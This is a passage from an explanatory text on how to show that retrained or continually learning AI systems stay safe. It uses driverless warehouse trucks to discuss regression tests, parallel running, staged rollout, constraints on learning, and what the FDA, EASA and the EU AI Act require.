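That argument is hard to make for a retrained network. Salako and colleagues suggest estimating the doubt from how often similar changes have reduced reliability. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of retrainings make the rate worse, a company would need 299 earlier retrainings, none of which made it worse, and would have to know the rate before and after each. Doubts also add up over successive updates. Having 99% confidence that each update is no worse than the previous version guarantees only 90% confidence that the tenth is no worse than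 the original, unless new evidence has been gathered since.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that using the old system's failure record as the prior for its replacement can be too optimistic, even if the replacement is certain to be better. In one example, the old system's average failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. If the new system passes 100,000 tests, the old prior gives it an average failure probability of 8.9 × 10^-6, but the worst case is 2.6 × 10^-5, three times as high. This is because an improvement may turn terrible systems, which testing would expose, into mediocre ones that pass.

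Similar reasoning applies if only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged driverless car that moves from winter to summer traffic. Difficult situations make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. The authors assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous for the car. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. The lower share of difficult situations makes the 90% plausible but does not determine it. The method does not yet cover software updates.

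### Checks before an update takes control

Developers can collect evidence about a new version before it controls a truck, most simply with a regression test, which runs it on recorded encounters, including all past failures. This test is good at exposing the loss of known abilities. In 100 recordings of people crouching behind pallets, the old version would fail about 7 times, and the version that had forgotten such cases would fail about 50 times (illustrative figures).

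A regression test does not give a failure rate for normal use, because the recordings are not a random sample of encounters. If the network was also trained on them, it may have memorised the right answers, so part of the archive should be kept out of the training data. The test will also miss a new blind spot if no recording contains the situation.

Running the new version in parallel gives better evidence about the rate. The new version receives the same sensor data as the version in control, and the truck logs its commands without carrying them out. The 200 trucks could collect 30,000 such hours in nine and a half days without exposing anyone to the new version. At that pace, they could demonstrate the rate for up to 38 updates a year, if every update passed on the first attempt. If all 38 were exactly at the target rate, about two would pass by luck (illustrative figures).

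Parallel running also allows a direct comparison, since both versions face the same encounters. The comparison uses only the encounters in which exactly one version issues an unsafe command. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to issue it, and the probability that the old version would do so in all of the first five such encounters would be 1/32, or about 3%. Five out of five would therefore be evidence that the update is an improvement, though not that it meets the target.

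The weakness is that the old version still controls the truck's route and speed. A new version that approaches corners faster would meet people at different distances, and they might react differently. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened, and the result depends on their model. Salako and Muhammad would log the software version with every decision. Without that record, nobody can assign the hours to the right version.

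After the parallel run, the operator can let the new version control a few trucks first. If its rate is ten times the target, it would issue about 22 unsafe commands in a week on the whole fleet, but only about one every two weeks on five trucks. However, the evidence from five trucks is weak. A week without an unsafe command bounds the rate only at 5.4 × 10^-3 per hour, which is 54 times the target (illustrative figures). A small first stage can therefore catch a disastrous update but not one that doubles the risk. The trucks in this stage should work in all parts of the warehouse, because otherwise the new version may be tested only in the easy aisles.

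Monitoring detects a worse rate only after people have been exposed to it, so it does not replace demonstrating the rate beforehand. The cumulative-sum alarm takes 14 days on average to detect that the rate has tripled. With weekly updates, the version responsible would usually have been replaced by then, after issuing about seven unsafe commands in its week of service (illustrative figures).

Software can enforce these checks. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and describes release systems that automatically block an update if it misses a safety threshold or if its origin cannot be verified. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluate them in realistic production settings. The value of blocking updates also depends on what the threshold measures. A release system that checks only average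 accuracy will let through the version that got worse at detecting crouching people.

### Limiting what learning may alter

A maker can also restrict learning so that it cannot undo what the test showed. In the trucks, a tested, frozen version could set a maximum speed for every situation, and the learning part could only choose a lower one:

speed command = the lower of the frozen version's command and the learned command.

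The function can issue an unsafe command only when the frozen version would also have issued one at that moment. The stronger assumption of Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues is reasonable for this kind of change.

Some doubt remains, because a truck that drives differently also meets different situations. People may be tempted to cross in front of slower trucks, and sudden drops in speed still need a separate limit. The rule also prevents the learning part from correcting the frozen version's needless stops. This is a sensible trade-off for a machine working among people, because unnecessary caution is much easier to notice and correct later than a rare failure to stop.

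Limiting learning to tasks that seem unrelated to safety offers less protection. If the trucks learn only which routes to take, the speed function stays the same, but they may start passing the loading door more often because that route is quickest. They would then encounter low sun more often, and the rate of unsafe commands would rise.

A conventional monitor that does not learn may keep the whole system's rate roughly constant while the AI it checks changes. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because learning also changes which errors the monitor has to catch.

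### What regulators allow

Makers of medical devices must normally make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law at the end of 2022, they can get future changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the approved plan need no new submission, whether people or software make them, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

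Such a plan reduces paperwork but not testing, because the FDA approves the method and the pass mark, and the maker still has to show that each new version passes. For the trucks, a plan might allow retraining on new recordings from the same sensors, and require each release to first pass a regression test and complete 30,000 hours (an illustrative figure) of parallel operation without a hazardous output.

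Many devices reach the American market by a simplified route if the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Littlewood and colleagues count this among the "no worse than the existing system" claims that several industries use, and note that nobody seems to have defined these notions formally. Without a definition, it is unclear how much of the older device's record should count for the new one.

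The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more restrictive. Its guidance on machine learning, including the second issue of its concept paper from March 2024, covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service. An aircraft maker can still retrain a model on the ground, but the retrained model is a change to an approved design and needs its own assessment. This position fits the statistics best, because a version of a model that learns in service may exist for only a few hours.

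The EU AI Act lets high-risk systems keep learning after they enter the market. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

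These articles set no maximum failure rate and do not specify how much evidence a provider needs after each learning step. A provider could state in the documentation that the trucks will stay below 10^-4 unsafe commands per hour (an illustrative figure) while they learn. On a plain reading, a version above that rate would fall outside the predetermined changes. But if the trucks learn daily, the provider would not have enough hours on any one version to know whether it exceeds the rate.
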